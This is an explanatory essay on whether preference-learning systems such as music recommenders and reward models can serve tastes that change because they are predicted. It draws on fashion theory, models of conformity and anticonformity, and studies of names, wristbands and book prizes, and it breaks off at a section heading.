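# Can preference-learning systems align to tastes that shift because they are predicted?

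## What it means for a taste to shift because it is predicted

A person can come to like something less, or more, because somebody has worked out that they like it and acted on that knowledge. A preference-learning system infers what people want from their clicks, ratings, comparisons or conversation, and then acts on the inference. Music and video apps use such systems to choose what to offer next, and companies that build AI assistants use them to shape how the assistants answer. Engineers usually assume that a taste exists before the system finds it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, also treats preferences as fixed targets.

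### How a preference-learning system works

A preference-learning system estimates a person's taste from their behaviour and acts on that estimate, which gives the person something new to respond to. Spotify lists searching, listening, skipping and saving among the actions it uses to estimate a listener's taste. In most recommenders, the estimate is an embedding, a long row of numbers that is similar for people with similar habits. The software scores songs against the embedding, offers the highest-scoring ones, and records what the listener does next. Much of the evidence about a listener's taste comes from the behaviour of strangers. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains that a common method called collaborative filtering assumes that people who have behaved alike will like the same things.

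A newer Spotify system, described in *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026), writes its estimate of a listener's taste in prose. A language model composes a short profile from a summary of the person's artists, genres, follows, hidden tracks and listening times. The listener can add a note such as "more jazz", which the system keeps separate from the behavioural record so that the model can distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones. To test whether a profile contained anything specific to its user, the researchers asked a language model to rank five tracks, one of which the user had gone on to play. The ranking scored 1 if that track came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The average score was 0.776 with the user's own profile, 0.656 with no profile, and 0.477 with another user's profile, which is barely above the 0.457 expected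 from a random order.

So the profile does describe a particular person, but it is harder to say whether it describes a taste that existed beforehand. Fazelnia and colleagues grant that there is no unique true profile to compare it with, and they tested it against later listening in an app that was already recommending music. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), Spotify attributes 35% of the discoveries on its platform in 2024 to personalised recommendations. A good score on later listening therefore cannot by itself show whether the system found an existing taste or helped to shape it.

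An AI assistant learns from a different kind of behaviour. Its developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use many such comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b, by the formula 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually pools the preferences of many people, and it may stay the same for months while their tastes change. For example, raters may have liked a certain warm opening phrase when few assistants used it, but find it formulaic once they all do.

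### A listener and three triggers

A listener might love little-known bands. She finds them as support acts and in other people's record collections, and hardly anyone she knows has heard of them. Her music app detects the pattern and fills her playlist with similar bands. A few months later, she is less keen on them all. The prediction was correct when the app made it but became false after the app acted on it. Acting on it involved several events, any of which could have put her off.

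The app may have told the listener what it predicted about her taste, which is called *announcement*. This was rare until recently, partly because people can't read their own taste in the row of numbers a system uses to represent it. The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026) says that for a decade Spotify never told listeners what it had concluded about them, but the company now does so routinely. Its year-end summary for 2025 gave each user a "listening age", which Michigan Public's *How old is your music taste?* (2025) explained is based on the era whose music the user played more than their peers did. Spotify's written profile, which reached paying listeners in the United States in September 2026, goes further. Spotify says it might point out that someone is starting to explore 1990s alternative rock. Suppose the app shows our listener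 a line about her fondness for obscure guitar bands and changes nothing else. If she then plays fewer of them, the announcement caused the change, perhaps through reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened.

Alternatively, the app can supply the music without comment, which is *catering*. The bands are as good and as obscure as before, but she no longer searches for them. If part of her pleasure was finding bands herself, a playlist that arrives full every Monday removes that part, even if she doesn't know that software made a prediction about her.

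With *spread*, the supply goes to other people, and she notices. Recommenders are built to spread items this way. According to Spotify's explanation of its recommendations, when many users interact with a search result, the company is likely to recommend it to others who search for similar things. Even if her own playlist stayed the same, she might lose interest in a band after finding that half her colleagues now have it on theirs.

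When a band becomes popular and she stops liking it, it is unclear what has changed. If her taste is a list of artists, it has shifted, since this band was on the list last year and no longer is. But if she likes bands that few people know, her taste is the same and the band has become too well known to suit it. Her behaviour fits both descriptions. A recommender that uses the list will record a change of taste and suggest new favourites. One that uses the more general description represents her more accurately, but whenever it recommends little-known bands to enough people at once, some of those bands become too well known to fit.

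One playlist can cause announcement, catering and spread in a single week, and a listener's record of skips will look much the same whichever trigger was at work. But the remedies differ. A company that kept its conclusions to itself would end announcement but not catering. A company that left her to search for herself, while pushing her favourite bands to everybody else, would end catering but make spread worse.

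### Changes that prediction does not cause

Tastes shift for many reasons, most of them unrelated to any prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the branch of machine learning that studies models whose use changes the data they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data can drift for many reasons, and that their field isolates the effect of putting the model to use. Applying the same restriction to a single taste, we can say that it shifts because it is predicted only if it would have developed differently had the system made the same prediction but not used it.

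This test needs tightening because it can count boredom as a reaction to prediction. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of repeated listening, draws on Bornstein's review of more than twenty years of experiments, in which liking for a thing rises over the first exposures, peaks and then falls. An older model by Berlyne explains this curve by saying that familiarity makes a song more welcome while overexposure makes it tedious. Suppose an app plays our listener one song forty times and she tires of it. The change meets the current test because the app's action caused it, yet she would have tired of the song just as fast if she had played it forty times herself. A fair comparison would therefore hold the number of hearings constant and check whether her liking also depended on being told about the prediction, on the song coming to her unasked, or on other people getting it too; if it depended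 on none of these, the change was boredom.

Changes in taste that come with age are easier to distinguish from those caused by prediction. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that adolescents give extra weight to novelty and peer approval, while older adults put more weight on emotional value and close relationships. A listener who drops obscure bands at thirty-five might have done so without the app. Outside trends are harder to distinguish, because to the listener they can look just like spread through the app. If a film features a little-known band on its soundtrack and the band becomes widely known within a month, she may be as irritated as if the app had spread it. The cause still matters to whoever runs the app, because they can change its recommendations but can't do anything about the film.

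Sometimes the taste never changed and the record was wrong. Spotify lets people exclude tracks from their profiles because sleep sounds and children's songs distort them. Asking people directly also produces errors. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. There is also less data for fans of obscure music. *Modeling Artist Preferences of Users with Different Music Consumption Patterns* (2019) notes that recommenders had served these listeners worse than fans of mainstream artists, mostly because so few people play the same music. A bad month of recommendations for our listener may mean only that the app had too little data. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, even in principle, observation alone cannot reveal both what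 a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it. Without added assumptions about what counts as rational, an observer cannot tell whether someone skipped a song because they disliked it or by mistake.

Existing tests are of limited help here. Fazelnia and colleagues regenerated their written profiles after three and seven days to see whether the text stayed stable, but the listeners' behaviour had barely changed in between. They acknowledge that the test measures the stability of the text more than any response to a real change of preference. They list short-term adaptation among the system's weaknesses, along with handling requests for less of something, which a listener who has lost interest in a genre would want to make.

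### Predictions that make themselves true or false

A prediction that changes its own outcome can be *self-fulfilling*, making itself more likely to come true, or *self-negating*, making itself less likely to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. In the first, a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. In the second, a traffic service predicts that a certain road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

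An operator who looks only at accuracy will notice self-negating predictions and miss self-fulfilling ones. The drivers are stuck within the hour, so the service can detect its error. But the click on the video is recorded as a success, even though the visitor might have clicked on almost anything in that position.

Our listener's case is eventually self-negating, but it may not start that way. In the first weeks she may well play what the playlist offers, if only because it is there, and the figures will look excellent. For someone else, the same playlist could be self-fulfilling throughout. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before preference and produces it. The experiments that Kanwal and Tran review suggest that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. A listener with no particular feeling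 about obscure bands might therefore become a devotee after a month of the same playlist that spoils our listener's taste for them.

The worry that a prediction can change what it predicts is older than computers. In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, published a book declaring economic forecasting impossible. Any widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). As Robert Leonard (2010) summarizes the reasoning in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, an economist's prediction can change the events it concerns, while an astronomer's has no effect on the stars. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with the duel between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each tries to guess what the other will guess, with no natural place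 to stop. In *The Limits of Economics* (1937) he maintained his conclusions and added that the future depends in part on what people expect of it, because they act on their expectations.

Morgenstern was right that forecasts of social events can alter those events, but this does not mean the forecasts must fail. The promoted video is a counterexample, because the prediction comes true through its own influence. In the 1950s, other economists showed that, under certain conditions, a published forecast can allow for its own effect and still be correct. The duel also does not fit our listener very well, because Moriarty is trying to outwit Holmes, while she is only losing interest in some bands. Something like the duel would begin if she learned that the app had started to allow for her reactions, and she then reacted to that.

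The designer of a preference-learning system still has to ask whether the system can correctly predict what someone like her will like after it has acted, and whether a correct prediction would serve her. Suppose she gives up on little-known bands, takes whatever the playlist offers, and becomes very easy to predict. The system's predictions are now accurate, but she no longer has the taste it set out to serve. She may be content with that, or she may wish she were still the kind of person who goes looking for bands. Philosophers call such a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. The designer couldn't tell from the system's accuracy whether she was content or had such a wish.

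## How the wish for distinction keeps tastes moving

A listener who drops a band because half her colleagues now play it is doing something sociologists described long before recommenders existed. They wrote mostly about clothes, and they thought people use taste to set themselves apart from others, which is called *distinction*. Their theories concern spread, where a person sees others getting the same thing. The theories are less useful for explaining announcement and catering, which can put someone off in private.

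### Imitation and differentiation

In his classic account, *Fashion*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel (1904) traced every fashion to two conflicting wishes. People want to imitate others, because imitation spares them the worry of choosing and gives them company in what they do, but they also want to stand out. A fashion satisfies both for a while, since a woman who wears it resembles her own circle and differs from everyone outside it.

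In Simmel's account, the upper classes adopt a new style, the classes below copy it, and the style no longer shows who belongs where. "As fashion spreads, it gradually goes to its doom," Simmel wrote. The upper classes then move to another style and the cycle repeats. Simmel thought the same thing happens between neighbouring sets within the upper classes, and that it becomes more frantic the closer the sets are to each other. Growing wealth speeds up the cycle, because clothes are among the easiest marks of rank to buy.

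Fashion needs both the wish to imitate and the wish for distinction. Simmel repeats a story that Florence had no ruling fashion in men's clothes around 1390 because every man dressed in his own way, so nobody was imitating. Venetian nobles supposedly had none either, because the law made them all wear black to keep the common people from noticing how few nobles there were. These anecdotes illustrate the theory more than they support it.

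Simmel also argued that people who deliberately avoid whatever is in style are still guided by it, since they have to watch it as closely as its followers do in order to do the opposite. He compared a whole class of such people to club-haters who form a club.

The American economist Thorstein Veblen had already given a similar account centred on money. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) he described conspicuous consumption, which is spending that displays wealth and works as a display only if other people can see that it is wasteful. One of his examples is a hand-made silver spoon that costs about a hundred times as much as an aluminium one and works no better. Its owner thinks it beautiful. If she learns that it is a clever machine-made imitation, Veblen guessed, her pleasure in it, including in its looks, will drop by 80 or 90 percent at once. She sincerely likes the spoon, but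 because she has learned to see costly things as beautiful, a fact about its price can change how it looks to her.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu extended this argument from possessions to culture. *Distinction* (1979) draws on surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. Those with the most education tended to favour Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, the middle classes Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue*, and manual workers *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu concluded that taste marks social position: "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." People pick up their tastes at home and at school and experience them as natural, so they don't have to be trying to impress anyone. When a work becomes popular, it loses value as a mark of education, and people of high social position come to prefer something rarer.

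If Bourdieu is right, asking people about their motives won't reveal much. Our listener could sincerely say that the band's new album is dull. But the surveys only show who liked what at one time in one country, so they don't show people giving up a piece of music because the wrong people had started to like it, which is the step that would make tastes move.

In 1950, the economist Harvey Leibenstein defined the *snob effect* as the fall in a person's demand for a good because other people are buying it. It is the reverse of the bandwagon effect, in which people want a thing more because others have it, and it differs from the Veblen effect, in which people want a thing more because it costs more. Suppose a price cut would raise sales of a handbag from 1,000 to 1,500 if buyers ignored one another. If 200 buyers drop out because too many others have the bag, sales reach only 1,300. Sales can't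 end up below 1,000, because the bag would then be rarer than before and those 200 buyers would have had no reason to drop out.

So the snob effect changes who carries the bag and makes sales respond less to price, but it doesn't by itself produce a cycle. Leibenstein compared one settled market with another, and tastes keep moving only if something stops the market from settling.

### Models in which no style lasts

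Edi Karni and David Schmeidler described one such mechanism, based on social class, in a model published in 1990. People belong to an upper or a lower class and choose among versions of a product that differ only in a feature such as colour. Upper-class people want a colour that their own class wears and the lower class does not, while lower-class people want to wear what the upper class wears. Everyone knows what everyone else wants and has chosen. New generations arrive while older ones are still around, so there are always people choosing a colour based on what others already wear. If the upper class wears red, newcomers from the lower class choose red, and the next upper-class newcomers have a reason to choose blue.

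The players in this model can see that the lower class will follow them into blue, but blue is still the better choice for now. Corneo and Jeanne point out in *A Theory of Fashion Based on Segmented Communication* (1994) that the cycles depend on which equilibrium the players settle into, where an equilibrium is a pattern of choices that nobody can improve on alone. Karni and Schmeidler therefore showed that endless change can happen when everyone chooses sensibly, not that it must.

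Kiminori Matsuyama (1992) modeled fashion without social classes. His players meet in random pairs, each wearing one of two styles. Conformists do better when they meet someone wearing the same style, and nonconformists do better when they meet someone wearing the other. Players occasionally get a chance to switch, and they choose whichever style currently gives them the better result, given what others are wearing. The outcome depends on the number of players of each type and on who tends to meet whom. Conformists who mostly meet one another settle permanently on one style, which Matsuyama called custom. If the two types meet often enough, styles can cycle forever, with nonconformists leaving the common style, conformists eventually following them, and nonconformists then leaving again.

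Real people probably don't divide neatly into two types. *Chunky Shoes* (2013) instead uses a range, from people who want a style that few others wear to people who want a popular one. A new style attracts the strongest nonconformists first. As it spreads, it appeals to "wanna be's" and finally to conformists, sometimes with a sudden tipping point on the way. In this model, fashions can keep cycling if people also have personal preferences for particular styles, regardless of how common those styles are.

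Sellers can have their own reasons to keep fashions changing. *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (Pesendorfer 1993), a working paper published in final form in 1995, models a designer who profits from the cycle. People in the model are either high or low types, where "type" can stand for education, wealth or anything else that makes someone good company. Everyone prefers to meet high types, and high types care about this more. People can't see each other's type, but they can see who has the latest design. Those who have it meet each other, as do those who don't.

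Suppose that 30 people in 100 are high types. At first the design is expensive and only those 30 buy it, so a buyer is certain to meet a high type. Once they have all bought, the designer can earn more only by selling to low types. Making another copy costs nothing, so the designer cuts the price to reach them. After 30 low types have bought, a buyer's chance of meeting a high type is one half. If all 100 buy, it is 30 percent, the same as if the design had never existed. High types will then pay well for something new. The designer pays the fixed cost of creating it, and the old design loses its value. When several designers compete, fashions in some equilibria change less often and cost more than under a single seller.

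Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004), in *Fashion Cycles in Economics*, attacked nearly every part of Pesendorfer's model. They complain that the design in it neither warms nor beautifies anyone and serves only as a way to meet other people who own it. They point out that a fashionable guest who finds others at a party in the same outfit is more likely to be dismayed than pleased, whereas in the model high types will pay more for a design when more high types have it. They also show that Pesendorfer dropped the words "the desire for change" from a quotation of Simmel without marking the omission. Pesendorfer's *Response to “Fashion Cycles in Economics”* restates the central mechanism, in which a fashion good separates people only while its price is high, and producers lower the price over time.

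The critics are right that this can't be a general theory of fashion, since it leaves out comfort, beauty and novelty, but the mechanism can be real without explaining everything. The complaint about identical outfits seems to me too hasty, because people may want the same label as their friends without wanting the same dress. The 1995 version also gives conditions under which all consumers would gain from a ban on fashion, which bears on whether such tastes should be satisfied at all.

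Corneo and Jeanne explain changing tastes by how news spreads. Their example is a town with natives, tourists and cafés. Everyone, including the tourists, prefers a café with a high proportion of natives. When tourists fill one café, some natives try a new one that is harder to reach. Anyone can see how mixed a café is, but people learn the new café's address only by word of mouth. Natives talk mostly to other natives, so the new café is full of natives at first. Eventually the tourists hear about it too, and the natives who most mind their presence look for another.

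In this model, the number of people at the new café depends on the gap between the share of natives who know the address and the share of tourists who do. With no gap, nobody goes there, because the new café would be no more native than the old one and harder to reach. A recommender app that gave everyone the address on the same day would close the gap at once, and the new café would never have its period of popularity.

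### Why people who try to differ end up alike

In *The Hipster Effect*, the mathematician Jonathan Touboul (2014) studied a population in which many people, whom he calls hipsters, want only to be unlike the majority. He calls everyone else mainstream. Each person has one of two styles, say bearded or shaven, which the model codes as s = +1 or s = −1. Each also perceives a trend, m, the average of other people's styles, which runs from −1 if everyone seems shaven to +1 if everyone seems bearded. The perceived trend lags by a delay, τ, because people take time to notice others' styles and respond.

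People switch styles at random moments, and the trend affects how often. An anticonformist switches at the rate 1 + tanh(βms), and a conformist at the rate 1 − tanh(βms). Here s is the person's own style (+1 for bearded, −1 for shaven), m is the average style people appear to have, and β measures how sharply people react to it. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1. With no visible trend, m is 0 and everyone switches at the normal rate of 1. If 900 of 1,000 anticonformists appear to have beards, m is 0.8. With β = 2, a bearded person then switches at 1.92 times the normal rate and a shaven one at 0.08 times.

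If people learn instantly what others are doing, this works well for the anticonformists. They shave quickly while beards are common, and the pressure to shave fades as the numbers even out. The population stays close to half bearded and half clean-shaven, which leaves each of them about as different from the rest as possible.

The group doesn't settle at an even split because people learn about changes late. When the real count reaches 500 bearded and 500 shaven, people still see the old count of 900 beards, so they keep shaving. By the time they learn of the change, most of them are shaven. As Touboul puts it, "they actually create the trends they will soon try to escape." They all notice the shaven majority at about the same time, grow beards, and overshoot in the other direction.

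For a large population in which everyone gives others the same weight, J, the average style z follows a single equation:

dz/dt = −2[z(t) + (2q − 1) tanh(βJ z(t − τ))]

Here q is the share of anticonformists. The first term pulls the population back towards an even mix, and the second is the reaction to old news. Whether the mix survives depends on the strength of that reaction, λ = (2q − 1)βJ. If λ is below 1, no delay is long enough to cause swings. Above 1 there is a critical delay:

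τ = (π − arctan √(λ² − 1)) / (2√(λ² − 1))

With λ = 2, the critical delay is about 0.604 times the average time a person keeps a style when they see no trend. If people would otherwise change style about once a year, a delay of just over seven months is enough to synchronise them, and a full cycle from beards to shaving and back then takes a little under two years. Touboul simulated 1,000 people with this value of λ, first with only anticonformists and then with anticonformists as two-thirds of the population. He tried delays of 0.5 and 0.7, and the critical delay lay between them in both cases.

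Anticonformists in the minority also end up alike, but for a simpler reason. If choices aren't too random, the conformist majority agrees on one style and nearly all the anticonformists take the other. When the two groups are the same size and there is no delay, Touboul found that they hold opposite styles for a while and then swap at irregular times. The time between swaps followed an exponential distribution, so knowing how long a fashion has lasted doesn't help predict how much longer it will last.

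Cycles can occur without any delay when the groups influence each other unequally. If conformists pay a lot of attention to anticonformists, and anticonformists react strongly against conformists, the conformists follow the anticonformists from style to style, much as in Matsuyama's model. In the cases Touboul simulated, the population kept cycling when choices were moderately random. Very random choices left no pattern, while very predictable ones could let the majority settle on one style for good.

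Anticonformists still synchronised when Touboul gave them ten styles to choose from instead of two. They made up a fifth of the population and always moved to the least common style. That simulation used a long delay of ten units of time, and he leaves a full study of many styles to later work. The model is also purely mathematical, with no data on actual beards. It shows that nonconformists can end up looking alike without hypocrisy or a secret wish to fit in, if they follow the same rule and are slow to learn what styles others have chosen.

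Faster information has opposite effects in the two models. A live count of who wears what would shorten the delay in Touboul's model and could keep the anticonformist majority from dressing alike. In Corneo and Jeanne's model, it would bring the tourists to the natives' style sooner. A recommender may have both effects, and one that works from last month's listening adds its own delay.

### A fixed rule behind changing tastes

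The title of Karni and Schmeidler's paper, *Fixed Preferences and Changing Tastes*, would suit most of these models. An upper-class player who wears red one year and blue the next wants the same thing both times, a colour that her own class wears and the other does not. She follows a fixed rule that depends on both the style and who else has it. Because who has each style keeps changing, the rule keeps leading her to a different one.

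Our listener's liking for little-known bands may be a rule of the same kind. To apply it, a system would need information that isn't in her listening history. For one of Leibenstein's snobs, it would need to know how many people have the thing. For Karni and Schmeidler's upper class, it would need to know which people have it. For Touboul's anticonformists, it would need to know what they believe others are wearing, and those beliefs may be months out of date.

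Economists like explanations of this kind, perhaps too much. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, observes that economic theory has mostly dealt with unstable preferences by adding inputs to people's utility functions. With enough inputs, one can fit a fixed rule to any behaviour after the fact, so the explanation has content only if it makes predictions in advance. For example, if the listener really cares about obscurity, a band that falls out of fashion should have some chance of winning her back.

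The models assume that the rule is fixed, so they aren't evidence that it is. Di Giovinazzo and Naimzada (2015), in *A model of fashion*, argue that economists lost what was original in Simmel when they turned the fashion cycle into models like these, and they offer one in which social interaction shapes the preferences themselves. Simmel's text gives some support to both sides. He suggested that each person probably needs a definite balance between standing out and blending in, and that someone who can't get it in one part of life looks for it in another. If so, a listener whose favourite bands have all become famous might turn to obscure films, and her music app would record only that she had stopped caring about obscure music.

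### Fashions without status rivalry

Many fashions seem to spread without anyone looking down on others. According to the trickle-across theory, styles pass between groups of similar standing with little delay. NIMI's *Fashion Design Technology*, a training textbook, cites as evidence that designers show the same look at high and low prices at the same time, so the rich get no head start. Other styles spread upwards from the street. Blue jeans spread in the mid-twentieth century partly as a political statement in praise of working people.

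Tastes can also drift by chance. If parents copy names from other parents at random and occasionally invent one, some names will become common and later fade, even though nobody minds how common they are. In 2004 Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan showed that such random copying reproduces the pattern of popularity in American baby names, with a few very common names and many rare ones. Corneo and Jeanne mention another cause, the informational cascade, in which people ignore their own judgement and copy those before them because they think the others know something. A little new information can then end the fashion suddenly. Sometimes people are simply bored, and Simmel listed the desire for change among the sources of fashion.

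Defenders of distinction have a good reply to part of this, which is that people can still set themselves apart when tastes move upward. *Trickle Round Signals* (2020) presents evidence that elites sometimes adopt things associated with low-status groups to distinguish themselves from the middle. A rich diner can eat street food without anyone mistaking him for poor, while someone in the middle runs more risk of that mistake. The style then goes from the bottom to the top and reaches the middle last.

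People can also seek distinction without a status hierarchy. Simmel noted that neighbouring groups of equal rank often develop sharply different fashions. *Identity Signaling with Social Capital* (2012) models this by dropping the assumption that everyone agrees on who ranks above whom. Groups can then diverge where earlier models produced only conformity. For example, fans of two kinds of metal music may work hard to avoid being mistaken for each other, even if they don't agree on which is superior.

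But if movement down, up and sideways all count as distinction, the direction in which a style travels no longer tells us much, and drift and boredom remain possible explanations for any particular decline. The better clue is who has taken up the style. A person who is bored with a song will tire of it whoever else is listening, and parents who copy names at random don't care whose child already has the name. Someone who wants distinction should abandon a style sooner when the newcomers are people she would rather not resemble, and researchers have looked for this pattern in the field.

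## What studies show about tastes dropped once they spread

*Who Drives Divergence?* (Berger and Heath, 2008) reports the best-known field test of this pattern. Assistants went door to door at Stanford University, selling yellow Livestrong wristbands for a cancer charity and asking students to wear them. They sold 38 in one dormitory and 38 in another across campus. A week later they sold 36 more in a third dormitory, next to the first. Its residents had asked for extra academic activities and had a reputation as the campus geeks. They ate in the same dining hall as students in the first dormitory, so those students, unlike the ones across campus, had plenty of chances to see them wearing the bands.

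Other assistants, who said they were running an unrelated survey, asked students before and after the second sale whether they had worn the band in the past two days. Wearing fell by 32% in the dormitory beside the geeks and by 6% across campus. Boredom can't easily explain the gap, because both groups had owned their bands for the same time. Dislike doesn't explain it well either, since students rated the geeks as neither likeable nor unlikeable, only as less like themselves than the residents of other dormitories. Students dropped the band because it had spread to different people.

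The experiment was very small, however. Its statistical test covered 36 students. The published figures match six of 19 wearers giving up the band in the first dormitory and one of 17 across campus. Berger and Heath report that chance would produce such a gap about one time in 20. With an exact test, which suits small counts better, the probability is about one in 11. The experiment also had only one dormitory of each kind, so an unrelated event in one building could have produced the same result. Berger and Heath concede that the number of new wearers may have put students off, whoever the wearers were.

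Another of their experiments suggests that people can stop displaying a taste without losing it. Seventy-six undergraduates read what looked like articles from the student newspaper. Some read that undergraduates ate the most junk food on campus, some read that graduate students did, and the rest read nothing about junk food. Later, in what seemed to be a separate study, they chose between pairs of snacks and drinks and took one of their choices home. Students who had read about graduate students picked less junk food when other people could see their choices, but the article made no detectable difference when they chose alone.

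With about a dozen students per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest private effect. Still, the distinction between public and private choices matters for a system that learns from behaviour. Our listener might take a band off the playlist her colleagues can see and keep playing it at home.

### Fast rises and fast falls

First names are useful for studying fashion because nobody advertises them and they don't depend on technology. Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens (2009) followed thousands of names in France and the United States over about a century. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they found that if one name reached the same level of popularity 10% faster than another, it then declined at a rate 12.5% higher. For example, Charlene and Tricia each peaked at about 0.2% of American girls born in a year. Charlene rose slowly from 1910 to around 1950 and declined slowly, while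 Tricia suddenly became popular in 1970 and was less popular than Charlene by 1980. Names that caught on faster also went to fewer babies overall.

To find out why, Berger and Le Mens asked 661 expectant parents how likely they were to choose each of 30 names. The parents saw no popularity figures, but they were less interested in names that had recently risen sharply, and they worried that such names would be short-lived fads. As in the wristband study, people avoid something because it has spread, but their motive is different. A parent may have nothing against the other parents who chose the name. She expects them to stop choosing it, and doesn't want her child's name to sound dated. If enough parents avoid a name for this reason, it will become less popular, as they predicted.

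The same pattern appears in at least one market where sellers do advertise. Rackowitz, Veseli and Clement (2023), in *Preventing Cultural Tastes from Losing Popularity*, found that clothing brands that gained popularity faster also lost it faster.

But matching speeds of rise and fall don't show that anyone disliked how common a name had become. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, modelled the spread of names as an infection with delay and memory. In their model, names adopted quickly were also abandoned quickly, without further assumptions such as a dislike of common names. The survey of parents is therefore better evidence of avoidance than the name records, even though it measured only what parents said they would do.

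Some evidence suggests that rarity itself helps a name. Neuroscience News' *What's in a Name?* describes Newberry's analysis of official US name records, in which the rarest names, at about one in 10,000 births, grew by an average of 1.4% a year, a small change compared with the sharp decline of a name like Tricia. Newberry attributes the diversity of names to pressure against conformity.

Studying only things that became popular and then collapsed can also mislead researchers. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, avoided this by tracking all 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2006. Their estimates imply that if two words of the same age each had 20 mentions last year, but one had 10 the year before and the other had 20, the rising word should get about 31% fewer mentions this year than the steady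 one. When they kept only the words that had become popular and then collapsed, the same comparison gave the rising word about 10% more.

So a collection of famous fads makes it look as if popularity feeds on itself, while the full record shows that rises tend to reverse. That doesn't show that people tire of words because others use them. Most of the words were very rare, and a rare word that gets a few extra mentions by chance will usually fall back the next year. Others, such as "Lewinsky", faded after the events that had put them in the news. Selection bias is a particular problem for the anecdotes that writers on fashion like to repeat, because nobody collects stories about people who kept wearing something after others adopted it. In one such anecdote, which Berger and Heath use, rich Britons gave up Burberry caps once football hooligans wore them.

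### When the audience changes and the taste does not

Popularity seems to make people like prize-winning books less. In *The Paradox of Publicity*, Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey (2014) studied thousands of Goodreads reviews of 64 English-language books that won or were finalists for prestigious awards between 2007 and 2011 (Social Science Space, 2014). The books formed 32 pairs, each matching the winner of an award such as the Booker Prize with a book that had been nominated and lost (Chicago Booth).

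Dawn's *The price of popularity* reports that winning books' average ratings fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two years after the award. The losing finalists' ratings held fairly steady, as University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* also reports. Comparing winners with finalists strengthens the study because judges had admired both books and both had received some publicity, so ordinary ageing should have affected their ratings about equally.

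Spread triggered the fall in ratings, but ratings can fall this way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 readers seek out a difficult novel and rate it 4.0 on average. It then wins a prize, and another 1,000 people read it who otherwise wouldn't have. If they give it an average of 3.5, the overall rating drops to 3.75, even though the original readers like the book as much as before.

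Kovács and Sharkey proposed this change of audience as one explanation and a snob effect as another, in which some readers mark a book down because it has become popular. The average rating can't show how much each contributes, so one has to compare people who read the book before the prize with people of similar earlier tastes who read it afterward. *Negative Positivity*, a later study of a wider range of prizes, also considers whether changing reading habits and new ways of sharing opinions play a part.

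The change of audience affects the evidence from names too. Most parents who named babies in 1980 had not named babies in 1970, so Tricia declined mostly because new parents chose other names, not because people gave up a name they had once chosen. The new parents may have disliked how common the name had become, but the records can't show a person reversing a preference. The wristband study can, because the students already owned the wristbands and had been wearing them.

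A recommender can produce the same illusion as a book prize. If our listener's app recommends one of her favourite bands to a million people, many of them will skip it, and the band's average figures will fall. An engineer might conclude that listeners have tired of the band, even though its original fans are playing it as often as ever. The average would have fallen because many of the new listeners don't like the band. If the app then withdrew the band from everyone, the original fans would lose something they still liked.

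### Avoiding what someone else has tried

People also avoid options that others have tried even when there is no audience to impress and almost nothing at stake. *Essays on Novelty and Familiarity Seeking in Temporal and Social Contexts* (Winet, 2023) reports experiments with 2,333 participants, most of whom played a treasure-hunting game. The game had four sites, each holding between 1 and 40 cents. Players learned what one site held, then chose a site and kept the money. 72% chose one of the unknown sites when they learned the amount from another player's visit, compared with 55% when the instructions stated it.

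The gap was larger when a computer simulation revealed the amount instead (71% against 44%). Students in China explored less overall but showed a similar gap (36% against 13%). In these experiments, spread to a single stranger triggered the effect.

Winet tested whether players avoided a site because they wanted to be different. The experiment separated the other player's choice from the other player's reward. In one version, the other player picked a site to reveal but received no money. In another, a computer assigned the other player a site and paid out its contents. Over three rounds, participants tried an unknown site 0.82 times on average in the first version and 1.70 times in the second, compared with 0.93 when a computer was the source. They avoided the other player's site only when that player had received its contents. Participants trying to be unique should have cared more about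 what the other player chose.

Winet's explanation is that people treat themselves and the other player as a team and want the team to have varied experiences. This fits the finding that the effect weakened when the sites took money away, since people are less eager to share in a stranger's losses. But in the first experiment, only about 5% of the reasons players in the social condition gave had anything to do with a team, so the explanation remains an inference from the pattern of choices.

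In a further experiment, closer to a recommender, Winet asked 605 people to imagine choosing one of four short videos, knowing only that one had a rating of 7 out of 10. When the rating came from the site's algorithm, 41% chose an unrated video, compared with 51% when it came from a user who had watched the rated one. It made little difference whether that user lived in the participant's town or in New Zealand.

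These results show some reluctance to follow another person to something new, in a setting where people lost little by exploring. They don show people abandoning a taste, because the participants had not tried any of the options before. Music app users might respond slightly less warmly to a song labelled "other listeners enjoyed this" than to the same song without that label, but the opposite could easily happen when people have more to lose from a bad choice.

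### A word that language models made common

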